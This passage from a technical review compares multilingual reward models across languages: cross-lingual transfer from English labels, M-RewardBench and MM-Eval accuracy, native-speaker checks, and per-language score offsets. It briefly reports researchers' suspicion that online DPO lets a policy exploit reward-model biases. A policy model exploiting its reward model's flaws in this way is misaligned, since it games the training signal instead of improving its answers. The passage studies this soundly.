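| Italian, average | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean, average | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese, average | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Chinese, ordinary chat only | −14.0 | −11.1 | −12.9 |

Each average combines ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming. The small models' lead came largely from reasoning, where the English-trained Llama model was ahead by 12.9 points in Korean and 26.7 in Chinese. When reasoning is excluded, the English-trained 3-billion-parameter models still led by 1.4 to 4.9 points in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but trailed by about two to three points in Chinese. The lead in reasoning may be large because machine translation damages mathematical explanations and code more than ordinary conversation, and English training pairs avoid that damage.

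On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model chose correctly only 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hong and colleagues report this drop in accuracy but don't explain it. Poor knowledge of Chinese is an unlikely cause, because reward models trained on Spanish and Italian translations did better on the same test. At 7 billion parameters, the four models trained on translations scored between 67.9% and 73.5% on Chinese chat, while the English-trained one scored 55.0%. Perhaps training on any machine-translated text helps a reward model on a machine-translated test. If so, the gap might be smaller on answers written directly in Chinese by Chinese speakers or language models.

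The 7-billion-parameter results show no special advantage for English, although Hong and colleagues call it a "lingua franca" for reward modelling. The model trained on Spanish translations was the most accurate on average in Spanish, Italian and Chinese, and only 0.3 points behind the English-trained model in Korean. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the multilingual reward model trained on human judgements also outscored the English-trained one on RM-Bench.

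All the labels in Hong and colleagues' experiment, including those in the Korean training data and the Korean test, came from the English datasets. The experiment therefore compares two ways of applying English-based labels in Korean. A reward model trained on Korean speakers' judgements might do better or worse, and it would be marked wrong on this test wherever Korean speakers disagreed with the English labels. In addition, 60,000 of the 108,000 pairs from which the team drew its training set were labelled by another reward model, not by people.

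### Measuring how training changes the hidden states

Hong and colleagues explain the success of English training by their finding that it changed the base model's hidden states least, while Korean training made them most alike across languages. They call this growing likeness representation collapse. To measure it, they put a reward model's hidden states for one passage in five languages into a table, one per row. From such a table one can calculate five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each of five perpendicular directions. The measure is the largest one's share of the total:

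f = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

f is 1 when all five hidden states point the same way, and 0.2 when they have equal length and are at right angles to one another. With two languages and hidden states of equal length, narrowing the angle between the hidden states from 60° to 30° raises f from 0.63 to 0.79.

Training on translations tended to raise f more in Llama than in Qwen, and it also reduced Llama's accuracy more. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse is harmful.

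Transfer depends on similarity between languages, but that similarity can also be treated as damage if a good hidden state keeps details specific to the language as well as representing the shared content. f doesn't distinguish between representing shared content and losing those details. A model that merely stopped representing which language it was reading would have a higher f, and in the calculation at the start of this section that would leave every ranking unchanged.

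The measure also compares versions of one passage, whereas a reward model has to distinguish different answers in one language. To link the measure to reward models, researchers would need to test whether good and bad Korean answers become harder to separate as f rises. They would also need to compare English training with training on text originally written in Korean, because the Korean training text was machine-translated and so differed from the English in more than language.

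### From accuracy to better answers

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train a policy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In all four languages, the English reward model was at least as useful as the one trained on translations. The two tied in Chinese, even though the English model had poor accuracy on Chinese chat.

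The size of the gain is unclear. The paper's introduction gives an average increase in win rate of 9.5% over the four languages, but its results section gives a largest increase of 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 published version contain both figures. An average can't be higher than the maximum, so either one figure is wrong or the 9.5% is relative to the original win rate. For instance, a rise from 50% to 54.75% is a relative increase of 9.5% but a rise of 4.75 percentage points.

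*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a much stronger reward model. Its developers built the 8-billion-parameter model by training Qwen3, a multilingual model, on English preferences only. It is 88.2% accurate across 23 languages on *M-RewardBench* (2024), a translated benchmark. The researchers used it to train two policies, EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters and a model from Cohere with 3 billion.

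Each policy wrote 64 answers to every prompt in English and six other European languages. The researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer about two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. Earlier work in English had found that this worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

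Zhang and colleagues expected this to work even if the reward model's scores ran higher in some languages than in others, since DPO needs only a correct ranking of two answers. When a Qwen model judged the answers, the trained EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The smaller policy improved more, winning between 55.5% and 66.3% of comparisons. A second judge, from Mistral, also rated the trained EuroLLM above the original in all seven languages, but it rated the smaller policy's original answers higher in English and Danish.

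EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, languages in which few developers could collect enough judgements to train a reward model. These results extend the evidence for transfer to languages with much less text than those in Wu and colleagues' experiments. But every language in the study is European and uses the Latin alphabet, and language models judged the answers instead of people. The reward model, its base model and the more favourable judge all come from the Qwen family or build on it, so they may favour the same kinds of answers.

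Training EuroLLM to imitate translated answers in all the languages lowered its average score on a set of language and knowledge tests in every language, by 3.8 to 9.9 points. DPO used translated prompts, but EuroLLM wrote both answers itself, and its average score never fell by more than 1.3 points.

The method worked less well when the answers came from another model. Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit from online DPO in a small trial, which covered only Danish and used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. They suspect that online DPO lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases.

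### Larger reward models and native judgements

Evidence from larger reward models also suggests that much of what a model learns from English judgements carries over to other languages. Anugraha and colleagues tested two generative reward models, each with 49 billion parameters, that NVIDIA had built from HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA trained one on English judgements and the other on a larger set that included 13 more languages.

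| Test | English-trained | Multilingual-trained |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, 23 languages | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MM-Eval, 18 languages | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| IndoPref, Indonesian | 69.6% | 68.4% |

The differences are about one point or less. The English-trained model was slightly ahead on IndoPref, the only one of the three with labels from Indonesian speakers. But HelpSteer3-Preference has so few Indonesian samples that the multilingual model had very little chance to learn Indonesian preferences.

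The advantage of multilingual training is clearer in a comparison of smaller generative models. Anugraha and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 72 languages, scored 84.8% on MM-Eval, compared with 80.0% for an English-trained model of the same size. However, the multilingual model was trained on about seven times as many examples. The base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 82.0% when the researchers asked it to judge without this extra training. The English examples had therefore not improved its judging on this test, and most of its ability in other languages must have come from earlier training by Qwen's developers.

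Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion for Korean. They wrote 90 questions in Korean about Korean culture and knowledge, collected answers from 31 language models, and had people rate the answers from 1 to 5. Then they asked 20 language models to choose between a good answer and a poor one. The best model chose correctly 89% of the time. After allowing for model size, a model's score on the English RewardBench predicted how often it chose correctly, while its knowledge of Korean made almost no difference.

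Much of judging may therefore be a general skill, such as checking whether an answer addresses the question. But the pairs were fairly easy to judge, because the good answer had to score above 3 and the poor one 2 or less. When Son and colleagues had people insert factual errors or misrepresentations of Korean culture into the answers, the judges often failed to notice or penalise the changes. A judge may have learned from English that accuracy matters and still not know enough about Korea to recognise a mistake.

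### Languages and tasks where transfer is weaker

Transfer depends on how well the base model handles the target language. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource languages of India. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in Irish and Maltese, so having little text in a language doesn't always prevent transfer. The Indian languages may be harder because of their scripts or because they are less like the languages that dominate pretraining, or the results may differ because of the reward models used.

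*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that improvements from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks carried over between languages, but that English was often not the best language to train on. The reward in this study did not come from a model of human preferences. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved results in Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Training in the target language itself had a larger advantage over transfer for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

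Some researchers are more sceptical of the whole approach. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that rewards based on translation or on a reward model from another language are "unfaithful" and produce poor preference data. *CAPO* (2025) warns that these methods often carry over wording and biases from the source language that may not match what people prefer. The successes described above don't rule out these problems, because AI judges measured most of them and may apply the same English-based standards as the reward models.

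Wu and colleagues also expect transfer to be weaker where the quality of an answer depends on culture. Their human tests covered summaries and general conversation in English and Spanish. A good summary of a news story has to be accurate, clear and complete in either language, so a reward model can learn much of how to judge one from English ratings. None of these experiments tested judgments that depend more on culture, such as how gently a Korean reply should refuse to write a false sick note.

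## How often reward models pick the better answer outside English

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and guessing would give about 50%. For classifiers and implicit reward models, researchers compare the scores of the two answers. A generative reward model usually reads both answers together and writes a verdict, from which a program extracts the "A" or "B". If the same pairs exist in English and Korean, the difference between the two accuracies depends on how much worse the model judges Korean answers, but also on the translation and the labels.

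### From RewardBench to M-RewardBench

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues built *M-RewardBench* from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English pairs. They translated the pairs with Google Translate, had people evaluate the translations, and removed pairs with several errors or with content that depends on English. For example, they removed a request for two words that rhyme with "moon" and a request to correct the grammar of a sentence whose only fault was an unnecessary comma. They also removed some technical tasks that machine translation handled badly, such as questions about Excel functions.

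This left 2,869 pairs per language: 296 from ordinary chat, 407 from harder chat, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning (mathematics and programming). The safety pairs test whether a model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful answer when it only sounds dangerous.

The paper counts 23 languages besides English, but its results list 22, probably because the benchmark has separate versions in simplified and traditional Chinese; Anugraha and colleagues report two sets of Chinese results. Later papers also disagree about the translation. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) says that professional human translators produced the version in every language, which contradicts the benchmark's own paper.

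A separate part of the benchmark tests whether reward models choose the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese. It has 800 pairs, with labels based on human translators' ratings. These are the only labels in the benchmark that were originally judgements of multilingual text. GPT-4o did best, with 82.5% accuracy. It chose correctly on 98% of the easier English-to-Chinese pairs but only 61% of the harder English-to-German pairs.

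### What the 2024 models could do

Gureja and colleagues report testing 25 models, though their full results list 23. Every model scored lower on average in the other languages than in English. Generative models dropped about 3 percentage points on average and at most 6, while classifiers and implicit reward models dropped more than 8 on average and over 13 in the worst cases. Models that did well in English usually did well in the other languages, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores.

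The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Model | Kind | Average | Best language | Worst language | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Generative | 76.6% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% | Korean, 74.3% | 74.3% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% | 75.4% |
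| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Classifier | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% | 62.6% |

Gemma 2 9B and the URM classifier have almost the same average accuracy, but the gap between best and worst languages is only 3.5 points for Gemma, compared with 15.8 for URM. A developer who compared only the averages would miss URM's weakness in Hebrew.

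Across all the models, the paper reports the highest accuracy in Portuguese (68.7%) and the lowest in Arabic (62.8%). These figures don't match its full results, which list 23 models. The average accuracy of those models is also highest in Portuguese, but at 70.5%, and it is lowest in Persian (64.1%) rather than Arabic (66.1%). In both sets of figures, the gap between the best and worst languages is about six points.

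The researchers found that reward models do better in languages with more available text. However, Romanian averages 68.6% in the full results, about four points more than Persian or Hindi, even though the classification they use ranks both above Romanian for available text. Romanian uses the Latin alphabet, and accuracy was highest in Latin and Cyrillic scripts. Comparisons of language families are less informative because some families have only one member in the benchmark. Turkish, for example, is the only Turkic language.

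Among the ten best models, accuracy fell outside English by roughly six points in each of the two chat categories and in safety, but by only about two in reasoning. The drop in reasoning may be smaller partly because program code looks much the same whatever language surrounds it. The weaker kinds of reward model struggled most with ordinary chat. The URM classifier and the Tülu 2 implicit model each lost more than 20 points there, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than two.

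### Different verdicts on the same pair

Two accuracies can be close even when a model changes its mind on many pairs. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs in English and in Korean, with these results:

| | Right in Korean | Wrong in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 75 | 10 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 85 of 100 pairs in English and in 80 of the same pairs in another language, but its verdicts differ on 15 pairs. Gureja and colleagues measured consistency between each model's verdicts in English and in every other language with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance. In this example, the verdicts differ in 0.15 of cases, while chance alone would make them differ in 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.29 of cases, so κ is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.48. No model achieved a kappa of 1, which would mean identical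 verdicts in both languages.

The most accurate models were not always the most consistent across languages. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B, although its average accuracy was almost five points lower. A model can be consistent by making the same mistakes in every language. Most of the disagreements were in the chat category. Generative models were more consistent on safety and reasoning, where the benchmark has a clearer standard for the correct answer.

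Kappa is also hard to compare between models of different accuracy. If a model is 95% accurate in both languages, chance agreement is 0.905. Five changed verdicts in 100 would give a kappa of 0.47, about the same as 15 changed verdicts in the example. The number of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

### How far accuracy has risen

Newer models have much smaller gaps between languages. Anugraha and colleagues tested several in October 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested others for *CroCo*, including the English-trained classifier from their own experiments. DIBJudge, a generative reward model from a different team, has the highest score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*.

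| Model | Kind | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of the 2024 models | Generative | 83.5% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 88.2% | – |
| Nemotron-Multilingual, 49B | Generative | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | Generative | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Generative | 90.8% | – |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 91.4% | 91.0% |

Three of these models also have English scores, which range from 1.6 points above their non-English scores to 0.4 points below. The two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same pairs, so differences this small mean little. All the newer models in the table have open weights and are small compared with the leading commercial models, which may do better still.

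Differences between languages have shrunk too. The accuracy of mR3's 8-billion-parameter version ranges from 86.6% in Persian to 90.6% in Portuguese, with 88.3% in Arabic and 88.5% in Korean. Classifiers still seem to vary more across languages than generative models do. Skywork's classifier, trained only on English preferences, averages 90.7% over the six western European languages that *CroCo* lists separately, which implies an average of about 87.3% over the other languages. For Qwen3.6, the two averages are 91.3% and 90.6%.

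Anugraha and colleagues' scores for generative reward models come from models that read answers in languages such as Korean or Arabic but reason in English. When the researchers made NVIDIA's English-trained Nemotron reason in the language of the answers, its average score fell from 88.3% to 77.0%. In Japanese, it fell from 87.0% to 68.5%. The 8-billion-parameter mR3, which has versions trained to reason in many languages, lost only about two points on average. A user who wants to read a reward model's reasoning in Japanese may therefore get less reliable judgments than the benchmark score suggests.

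### The native-speaker check

All these scores measure agreement with labels that came from English. To check whether the labels still held after translation, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which of two answers they preferred, showing the answers in random order. They measured agreement with the original labels before and after a stage of filtering and refinement. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter mR3 for comparison.

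| Language | Speakers' agreement before | Speakers' agreement after | mR3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% | 88.9% |

The researchers conclude that translation and filtering preserved the original preferences, but the later figures are not an independent test of this. Most disagreements concerned safety pairs, where annotators had chosen a helpful but potentially harmful answer over a refusal. The team classed these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and changed the labels to match what the safety category was meant to test. The rise to between 94% and 98% therefore came both from removing bad translations and from agreeing on which rule to apply.

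That procedure is reasonable for testing whether a model follows a safety policy. The first column is better evidence of what Hindi or Spanish speakers prefer, because it records their choices before anyone discussed them. Even those figures are hard to interpret without a matching test in English. If English speakers also disagreed with RewardBench's labels 15% of the time, the disagreement would have little to do with language.

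In all three languages, mR3 matched the labels more often than native speakers did before refinement. The comparison is rough, because the speakers judged only a sample and the filtering removed some of their pairs. But it suggests that some of the accuracy beyond about 85% comes from knowing the benchmark's rules, such as when to prefer a refusal. A reward model can learn those rules from English data with similar rules and apply them in Hindi more consistently than a Hindi speaker who hasn't been told them.

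### Chess, sleeping pills and herbal tea

An appendix to the paper describes a smaller study, in which authors who were native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish judged 50 randomly chosen pairs. The team compared their choices with the English labels and with the choices of Llama 3.1 8B. It presents three Indonesian examples:

- A user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess. The answer marked "chosen" gives advice on strategy. The other refuses to help anyone hurt or destroy people, even metaphorically.
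- A user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a large number of sleeping pills. The chosen answer declines to give information, while the other warns of serious complications and death.
- An anxious user asks about valerian root and kava. The chosen answer declines to explain how to prepare home remedies, and the other offers general guidelines.

The paper's main text calls such cases preference inversions, in which a native speaker reversed the English label, but the caption to the examples describes them as cases where a reward model's ranking differed from a native speaker's. If the main text is right, the Indonesian speaker preferred a refusal to help with chess, which would be surprising. The caption's description is more plausible, at least for that pair, because it would mean that the speaker preferred the chess advice and the reward model scored the refusal higher.

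Even if the speaker did reverse the other two labels, the examples are weak evidence of a cultural difference, because English speakers might also want a warning about sleeping pills instead of a refusal. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences. Preferences about refusals could plausibly differ between communities, but the examples show that the benchmark's labels for refusals are also the ones that depend most on a policy.

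### Translation errors that look like judging errors

Gureja and colleagues also translated the benchmark with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. The reward models' accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher on the Google Translate version, and earlier studies had found Google Translate to be the better translator. Generative models' accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average outside English, so remaining translation errors could explain a good part of that drop.

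A simple calculation shows how few damaged pairs this would take. Suppose translation erases the difference between the two answers in a share t of pairs, so that the reward model can only guess on those. An accuracy of a then becomes

(1 − t) × a + t × 0.5

and the loss is t × (a − 0.5). For a model that is 90% accurate in English, a loss of 3 points requires t to be 7.5%. Its ability to judge the language need not be any worse.

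Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the choice of translator had a larger effect in a benchmark for judges that read both images and text. The judge Qwen3-VL-32B scored 68.8% with translations by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the main results use, but 64.4% and 58.1% with translations by two weaker versions of Gemini. The different sizes of Qwen3-VL ranked in the same order with all three translators. A translated benchmark can therefore rank models fairly well and still give a misleading idea of how much worse they are outside English.

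Machine translation could also make a test too easy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave judges a passage written by a person and a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. They tested ten languages at each of three levels of available text, with 200 examples per language, and presented every pair in both orders. Their measure is

bias = consistent verdicts for the machine version ÷ all consistent verdicts

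where a verdict is consistent if it stays the same when the order is reversed. GPT-4o chose the machine version more often in low-resource languages. Across the tests, judges tended to favour text whose internal representation was closer to that of English, and text that was easier to predict from an English translation.

Both answers in an M-RewardBench pair are machine translations, so this bias wouldn't directly favour one of them. But if judges handle English-like text best, their scores on translated answers may overstate how well they judge answers written naturally in Korean. DIBJudge is trained to reduce the bias, and on one test it chose the machine version in 8% of consistent verdicts, compared with 25% for a conventionally trained judge.

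### Close to the ceiling

M-RewardBench also shares RewardBench's main limitation, that the best models have little room to improve. The 14-billion-parameter mR3 scores 96.4% in reasoning, which makes up half the pairs, and 81.4% in harder chat. A model with 91% overall accuracy disagrees with about 260 of the 2,869 labels in each language. Native speakers still disagreed with 2% to 6% of the labels they checked after refinement, so disputed labels may account for a noticeable part of the apparent error.

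Gureja and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether reward models that score higher on M-RewardBench produce better policies. A developer can use the benchmark to rule out a reward model that fails in Hebrew or Hindi, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models that score 89% and 91%.

### A benchmark that isn't a translation of RewardBench

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, assembled pairs separately for each language instead of translating an English benchmark for judges. Their main test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Basque, Galician and Swahili, though each category covers only some of them:

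| Category | Pairs | Languages | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Correct solution to a mathematics problem | Wrong solution |
| Language hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | Normal answer | The same answer with some words switched to other languages |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Refusal of a harmful request | Harmful answer |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Correct answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | Wrong answer |
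| Chat | 444 | 7 | Answer that OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked higher | Answer they ranked lower |

Twelve reward models from 2024 averaged 68.9% accuracy, and the best, a classifier from Skywork, reached 82.1%. In low-resource languages, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English for linguistics and 18.4% lower for safety. In reasoning, however, the reward models did better in low-resource languages. Son, Yoon and colleagues think this is because the language model that wrote the wrong solutions made more obvious mistakes in those languages. Writing answer pairs separately for each language avoids some translation problems, but the pairs can differ in difficulty, so a higher score in Swahili than in English doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges Swahili answers better.

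Newer models score much higher overall, with 86.1% for the 14-billion-parameter mR3 and 87.5% for DIBJudge. The gains do not seem to extend to chat. The column headings in Anugraha and colleagues' breakdown by category appear to be in the wrong order. The figures under "Language Hallucinations" correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 444, the size of the chat category, but often not out of 1,203, the size of the hallucination category. If these are the chat results, mR3 agreed with the volunteers on 65% of pairs and the English-trained Nemotron on 71%, compared with 75% for the best 2024 model.

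People often disagree about which chat answer is better, as OpenAI's contractors did, so no model could get close to 100% on pairs of chat answers. The recent gains on MM-Eval would then come mostly from tasks with a definite right answer or a fixed rule, such as mathematics, refusals and spotting words in the wrong language.

The safety results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The English-trained Nemotron scored 86% on safety in M-RewardBench, but it chose the refusal in 33% of MM-Eval's safety pairs, with the headings corrected in the same way. Many 2024 models were also below 50% on those pairs. Son, Yoon and colleagues attribute this to prompts designed to mislead. A single figure for "safety in 20 languages" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

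Son, Yoon and colleagues also tested judges on the same reading-comprehension material in 122 languages. The judge had to tell a coherent exercise from one whose passage, question and answers came from different exercises. In languages with less text available, judges gave the good exercises lower scores and the bad ones higher scores. The researchers divided each language's gap between good and bad scores by the largest gap in any language, then averaged the results, so a judge with an equally wide gap in every language would get 1. GPT-4 scored 0.85, and a Skywork classifier scored 0.56.

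A reward model that gives better and worse answers in a language similar scores can still rank every pair correctly, but it may train a policy slowly in that language. According to the abstract of a later version of *MM-Eval*, the benchmark's results correlate more strongly with reward models' performance in best-of-n sampling than other benchmarks' results do.

### Judging answers about images

Laskar and colleagues tested 22 models that can read both images and text, in the languages of M-RewardBench plus Bengali and Kazakh. In one example, a model judged two descriptions of a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. It chose the accurate description in English, but in French it preferred the one that included an invented inscription on the bench.

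On the part with existing preference labels, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 81.3% and varied little between languages, scoring 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8% but fell to 62.0% in Kazakh, the hardest language for most models. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically to judge answers about images, averaged 49.5%, no better than guessing. Some other models also scored below 50%, partly because the researchers marked a verdict wrong if their program couldn't read it.

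GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better. Its results by task resemble those for text. It was correct on 87.7% of mathematical pairs and 83.6% of pairs about invented details, but only 60.9% of pairs with general requests. A model can therefore score evenly across languages and still be weak at judging open-ended tasks in all of them.

GPT-5 labeled a second part of the benchmark, which covers charts. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with its labels in 93.5% of 300 sampled cases. The evaluators were specialists in language technology, data science and computer vision, so they could check whether an answer described a chart correctly. But their agreement is weak evidence of what readers in 25 languages would prefer.

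### What a native test would need

IndoPref, the Indonesian dataset with native speakers' prompts and judgements, gives some idea of how much results could differ on a native test. The 8-billion-parameter mR3 scores 87.9% on the Indonesian version of M-RewardBench but 72.9% on IndoPref, where it scores 84.7% on open questions and 45.8%, worse than chance, on translation tasks. Some of the 15-point difference may reflect Indonesian preferences that English labels miss. But the IndoPref answers may also be closer in quality, and there is no English counterpart to IndoPref to show how much of the gap is unrelated to Indonesian.

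A better test would collect English and Korean judgements in the same way. Speakers of each language would write the prompts, and language models would answer in the same language, so that neither set contained translated text. Several people would judge each pair without seeing an official label or discussing their choices. The researchers would publish every vote, along with basic information about the voters, because a single label can't show whether a reward model disagrees with nearly all the voters or only 55% of them. They could then compare how often the model agrees with a typical Korean speaker to how often two Korean speakers agree with each other, and do the same in English.

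The test should also separate factual mistakes from differences in taste. If a reward model scores a false statement about Korean law above a true one, Korean speakers can show that the statement is false. But if it scores a blunt refusal above the gentler one they prefer, it may have applied the English annotators' preference correctly. A poor translation can also look like a difference in taste, so bilingual translators could prepare some pairs of answers in both languages and check that the two answers differ in the same way in each, including in tone. English and Korean speakers would then judge the same pairs.

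The number of pairs matters less than these choices. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% is about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one between M-RewardBench and IndoPref. A developer who plans to train a policy would also want some pairs to come from that policy.

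## How the same answer gets different scores in different languages

A reward model can rank two answers correctly in both English and Ukrainian and still score the Ukrainian versions much higher, a difference that pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2026) compared the scores in 23 languages, using the English answers in RewardBench and their translations in M-RewardBench. Answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, although language models generally perform worse in those languages.

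### Higher scores where there is less text

The team tested four classifier reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and four language models prompted to rate answers from 1 to 5. Each model scored 100 answers per language in each of four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The team used only "rejected" answers, the worse ones in their pairs, because scores for good answers cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between languages.

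The prompted judges' average ratings ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. On average, the reward models scored Greek highest, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and scored English lowest. Languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to get higher average reward scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites. Indonesian was an exception, scoring as low as Chinese. The trend may not hold for languages with much less text, since none of the 23 languages has as little as Guarani or Chichewa, and the paper's table classes even Hindi and Arabic as high-resource.

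The size of the effect depends on the reward model. Language accounted for 16.5% of the variation in one model's scores for harder chat, but only 0.7% of the variation in another's for reasoning. The models' rankings of the languages were mostly similar at the top and bottom, but much less so in between.

Two newer judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on safety and harder chat. Their average ratings differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. The paper calls both frontier models, but they date from 2025 and much stronger models now exist.

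### One threshold for every language

Developers often compare a score with a fixed threshold, for example to block unsafe answers or choose training examples. Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages at the median score, so about half of all answers passed, and compared the share that passed in each language. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates was 20 points in reasoning, 34 in chat, 37 in safety and 43 in harder chat. Even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, pass rates differed by up to 34 points between languages.

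One of the reward models, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Skywork, ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But it accepted 23% of the rejected answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. This 44-point gap exceeds the paper's stated maximum of 43, probably because the 43 is an average over the four reward models.

In one of these pairs, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The chosen answer disputes the premise and the rejected one accepts it. Skywork's model ranks the two correctly in both languages, but it scores the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with any threshold between those scores would reject the English version of that answer and accept the Ukrainian one.

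The paper reports that its global threshold did that. This is hard to reconcile with the median scores for the same model's safety answers, which were −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A threshold near those values would let both versions through. Perhaps the two analyses used different answers. A real safety filter should block nearly all bad answers, not half of them, and the gap could be larger or smaller at a stricter threshold.

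### Why accuracy cannot reveal an offset

Adding a constant b to every score in one language doesn't change their ranking, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change which replies pass a fixed threshold. If the warm and blunt replies about the presentation score 1.2 and 0.4 in English, and 2.2 and 1.4 in a language where b is 1, a threshold of 1.3 would reject both replies in English and accept both in the other language.

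More preference pairs within each language would not remove the offset b, because both answers in a pair share it and it cancels in the training loss. Only pairs that compare answers in different languages could determine b.

### When an offset affects training

The offset b can affect reinforcement learning only if the policy's competing answers are in different languages. If they are all in the same language, subtracting the group's average reward removes b. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, b then multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, e^(b/β), which cancels when the weights are normalized. Best-of-n sampling and DPO pairs are also unaffected when the compared answers are in the same language, because they all have the same b.

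The offset no longer cancels if the policy can choose the language. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers in the favoured language, and suppose that answers in the two languages are otherwise equally good. The best policy's share is then

p′ = p × e^(b/β) ÷ (p × e^(b/β) + 1 − p)

If the favoured language's starting share p is 10%, the offset b is 1 and β is 0.5, the factor e^(b/β) is e², or about 7.39. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 7.39:9 and the language's share from 10% to 45%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real policy and reward model. The table shows how the result changes with the offset and the starting share, with β still at 0.5.

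| Offset | Share if it starts at 10% | Share if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 5.2% |

A policy that almost never changes language therefore has some protection against a moderate offset, but one that already answers some Indonesian prompts in English has much less.

The Cambridge measurements can't go directly into this formula, because they come from translating the prompt and the answer together, whereas here only the answer's language changes. A reward model might give a Hindi answer to an English prompt a lower score for being in the wrong language, and this penalty could outweigh any bonus for Hindi. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a closer test, which kept each prompt in its original language and scored its answer in ten languages. The consistency of the scores varied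 considerably with the reward model and the language of the prompt, and better reward models were more consistent overall. But the measure uses only the size of each difference, so it doesn't show which languages scored higher.

### Policies that changed language

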